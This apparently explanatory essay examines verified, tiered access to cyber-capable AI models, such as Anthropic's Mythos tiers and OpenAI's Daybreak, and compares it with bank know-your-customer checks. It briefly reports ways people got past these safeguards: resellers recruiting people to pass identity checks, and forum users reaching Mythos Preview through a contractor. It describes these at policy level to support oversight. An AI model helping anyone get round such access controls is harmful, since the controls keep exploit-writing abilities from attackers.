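Anthropic first tried this on a large scale in April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it would share the model with 11 large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to find and fix flaws in their own products and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use.

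In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. It chose them mainly for how much damage an attack on their software could do. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access to the model.

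That spring the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic denied that computing power was a constraint and described its talks with the government as collaborative (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026)).

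The best evidence on results comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), which compares 13 American organisations in the programme with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's rules shut out. Relative to the Chinese firms, the members more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The increase in disclosures began in March, when some members already had early access.

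Mosk also found that the share of members' disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%. The share fell only because members disclosed more flaws, as the number exploited didn't change. For example, if attackers exploit 14 of the 1,000 flaws a company discloses one year and 14 of 2,800 the next, the share falls from 1.4% to 0.5%. The study is stronger evidence that publishing many more flaws did not help attackers.

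The comparison has other weaknesses. Anthropic chose the members, Chinese firms disclose flaws under different laws, and Mosk couldn't observe how soon users installed the fixes. Finding flaws may also no longer be the hardest part, since Anthropic identified the bottleneck as verifying, disclosing and repairing them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a July 2026 model of when to release AI systems, therefore recommends tying early access for defenders to milestones such as tested patches and help for organisations that couldn't otherwise deliver them.

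Some of this work doesn't need a restricted model. CyberScoop reports that Claude Security, a scanning product that then ran on the publicly available Claude Opus 4.8, helped patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic still pairs a public Fable model with a restricted Mythos one, and Fable's safeguards cover biology as well as hacking. Most users seem to lose little by using Fable instead of Mythos. On a test of scientific research tasks in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

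Anthropic introduced a middle option in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Business customers can have Mythos scan their code and return a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they can't give it other instructions. A hospital could use this service without having its staff vetted. The method still carries some risk, because an attacker might submit a copy of another organisation's open-source code and exploit the flaws Mythos lists.

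In October, Anthropic opened Mythos to many more applicants through three tiers of approval and moved Glasswing's members to the highest tier. The table compares these tiers, from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, with the two tiers of OpenAI's Daybreak.

| Tier | Who can apply | What the provider considers | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense | Individuals and organisations | Identity, the applicant's security work, basic account security | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws |
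| Anthropic: Red Team | Organisations, for up to 75 users | The above, plus proof of expertise and stricter security | Authorised practice attacks, writing code that exploits flaws |
| Anthropic: Specialized | Organisations, for up to 25 users | The above, plus a detailed review with the US government | Practice attacks on systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity, intended use, risk, likely benefit to security | Fewer refusals from some general models |
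| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | The same factors | Fewer refusals from the newest models, and access to specialised ones |

Anthropic asks for much more evidence at each higher tier. An independent researcher applying for Defense Access has to pass Anthropic's identity check and describe their work. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without recognised credentials must have been registered for at least a year, employ two or more certified testers and supply recent evidence of its work, such as a client reference.

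Within six months, access to Mythos had widened from about 50 chosen organisations to individuals with an ordinary paid account, although many safeguards stay on at the lowest tier. A small list would have protected less over time anyway. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

### OpenAI's wider door

OpenAI admitted more people than Anthropic from the start. It launched its cyber defence programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. In April it announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (TestingCatalog). Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this expansion with Anthropic's much narrower release of Mythos Preview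 a week earlier.

Users in OpenAI's highest tier could use GPT-5.4-Cyber to look for flaws in finished software without seeing the source code. Today, organisations need separate approval to use the strongest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, even if they already have Daybreak Red. An approved organisation must also switch on the extra abilities for particular staff or projects, so most employees never receive them. Customers may not resell this access or pass other people's requests through it.

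Much less is known about the results. Mosk studied only Anthropic's programme, and the number of people OpenAI planned to admit is not evidence that those people made software safer.

### What banks check

These programmes resemble the know-your-customer checks banks use to prevent money laundering. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) describes the international standard, which requires a bank to verify a customer's identity, find out who really owns a business customer, and understand what the account is for. American banks must also watch for suspicious transactions and update their information when a customer's risk changes, according to *Provable Compliance* (2026).

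Anthropic's programme already has a version of each part:

| Part of a check | Anthropic's version |
|---|---|
| Identity | Photo ID for a person, registration number for a business |
| Ownership | The separate rule against majority ownership from unsupported regions |
| Purpose | A description of the security work, and proof of expertise for higher tiers |
| Continuing review | Stored requests that Anthropic can monitor for misuse |
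| Revocation | Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time |

Researchers have proposed similar rules for rented computing power. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews a proposal by Egan and Heim that the US government require cloud companies to check customers who rent enough computing power to develop advanced AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes using such checks, along with audits and usage logs, to help enforce a worldwide pause on the largest training runs. A cloud company could also compare a customer's stated purpose with its actual business, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests for chip sales.

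Ansari points out that such checks are easier for computing power than for a finished model. Someone training a large model is usually a big, identifiable customer running a long job, whereas requests to a finished model are small, frequent and often written by software. Verified access makes checking users more manageable because the provider has to investigate only the minority who want access to dangerous abilities.

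Proposals for models follow the same pattern. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would offer the most capable systems only to identified users, log what they do and allow their access to be revoked, so that some party is accountable for every use. In biology, *BioTIER* (2026) recommends three levels of access. Models would withhold the most dangerous information from nearly everyone, give a second category to verified scientists whose institutions supervise them, and leave the rest open. When *BioTIER* came out in July, nobody had systematically put such checks into practice for AI and biology. Anthropic has since opened a verification programme for life scientists.

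### Are the banks' checks worth copying?

Banks' experience only partly supports verifying users. Banks traditionally rated a customer's risk when the account was opened, using facts such as nationality, occupation and source of money. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) criticises these ratings because they often stayed the same unless someone updated them by hand, so banks missed changes in behaviour. An AI provider that checked a user's passport once and did no further checks would miss such changes too.

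Repeating the same checks won't necessarily make verification more effective. In February 2026 the US Treasury's financial crime agency, FinCEN, stopped requiring banks to verify a company's owners again each time the company opened another account. Banks must still make the first check and update it when they see a new risk. The change suggests the agency thought the repeated checks achieved too little to justify their cost.

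A legal duty to check customers also doesn't guarantee that anyone does it well, as the shell company experiments showed. It is hard to measure how much crime the checks prevent per dollar, because criminals who are put off never appear in a bank's records. For AI providers, the more useful lesson is probably that a modest check at the start, followed by close attention to what approved users do, catches more for the money than an elaborate form that nobody looks at again.

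### Can a malicious user get approved anyway?

Resellers reportedly responded to Anthropic's April 2026 identity checks by recruiting people to pass them, and they could do the same if only verified users were admitted. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call validating customers' information a "wicked problem", meaning an open-ended one with no purely technical fix.

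A borrowed passport might be enough to get Defense Access, but Red Team Access would also require an established firm and certified staff. This makes a ban much harder to recover from. Replacing an ordinary account may take an hour and a few dollars, but replacing a testing firm with a year of history takes at least a year. An intelligence agency can wait that long, or may already control a suitable company, so the higher tiers should work better against criminals than against states.

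Providers can also make approved accounts harder to share. Software usually logs in to a model with an API key, a kind of password that a thief or reseller can copy. Anthropic makes organisations replace these keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will no longer accept long-lived keys for Defense Access.

**Insiders** are a different problem because they have passed the check or work for someone who has. On the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). They got in partly because one of them worked for an outside contractor (Fortune, 2026). They reportedly used the model regularly, but not for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems (Arab News'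 *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026)).

Vetting customers more strictly would not have closed that route. For its higher tiers, Anthropic now limits the number of users and requires background checks and company-controlled devices, which should make similar leaks less likely among customers. But it asks organisations to attest to having these controls, so the protection depends partly on their honesty.

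### What happens to privacy?

Applicants must submit identity documents, and Anthropic normally keeps Mythos users' requests for 30 days to check for misuse. A security team's requests may describe flaws that haven't been fixed yet, which would make the stored records valuable to a thief. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes on privacy more than monitoring a training run does.

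Anthropic exempts some organisations, and is developing a system to keep the records on the customer's own infrastructure. The stronger reply is that most people never have to apply, whereas a nationality ban requires checking the nationality of every user, even those who only want help with a spreadsheet.

### Who gets left out?

Defenders with little money or no well-known employer have the most trouble getting approved, though they often need the most help. *Asymmetry by Design* warned in 2025 that tiered access could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders. It named water utilities, schools and healthcare facilities as frequent targets that can't afford good security, and proposed favouring software suppliers and security companies, whose work protects many others.

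Project Glasswing largely followed that advice. Mosk's study measured the effect on independent researchers, who earn money by reporting flaws to software companies and had no access to Mythos Preview. Those who had worked only on the members' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. They didn't leave the profession, and other companies' users may have gained from the extra attention. Since October, such researchers have been able to apply for access to Mythos.

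Foreign defenders have a more serious complaint. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (June 2026), which is about Africa, objects that the programme included no African organisation and that no African government could change this, because a private American company made the decision. If attackers get comparable models within a year, countries outside the programme will not have had time to prepare.

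Anthropic has answered part of this objection. It has opened applications to individuals, put $35 million of credits into open-source security, and cut the price of Mythos by about two-thirds since the preview. But some help has been limited to the United States, such as a programme, separate from Mythos, that StateScoop says gives state, local, tribal and territorial governments free use of Anthropic's public models.

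Firms in China and Russia can't apply. That may be sensible for a company that its government could force to share the model, but Huawei and Lenovo sell worldwide, so a flaw that Huawei misses can also harm a customer in a country where Anthropic offers its models.

### Who judges the applicants?

Verified access requires a provider to decide whom to trust instead of having to identify its enemies. Anthropic can withdraw approval at its "sole discretion", and OpenAI considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", a very broad test. Both companies also sell security products, so they may have to judge applications from competitors.

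Outside supervision is limited. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies and found that independent oversight was largely missing. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. Those policies cover much more than access, but the findings suggest that a rejected applicant would have few people to appeal to. Anthropic does publish detailed criteria and lets applicants try again after seven days. When it launched Project Glasswing, it also suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run such work.

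A government could decide who qualifies instead, and the US government already helps to review every application for Anthropic's highest tier. It may know about threats that Anthropic can't see, but it could also favour its own citizens. Anthropic doesn't list citizenship as a requirement for any tier, but when the government began to relax its June order, it first allowed approved American organisations to use Mythos 5 again.

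Exclusion by nationality would be harder to notice in a verification system than in a ban. The June order had to state whom it covered, so a company could challenge it in court and members of Congress could question it. An official who wanted to keep foreigners out of the highest tier could leave their applications undecided, and Anthropic sets no target time for those decisions. If Anthropic published approval rates and waiting times by country, outsiders could see whether this was happening.
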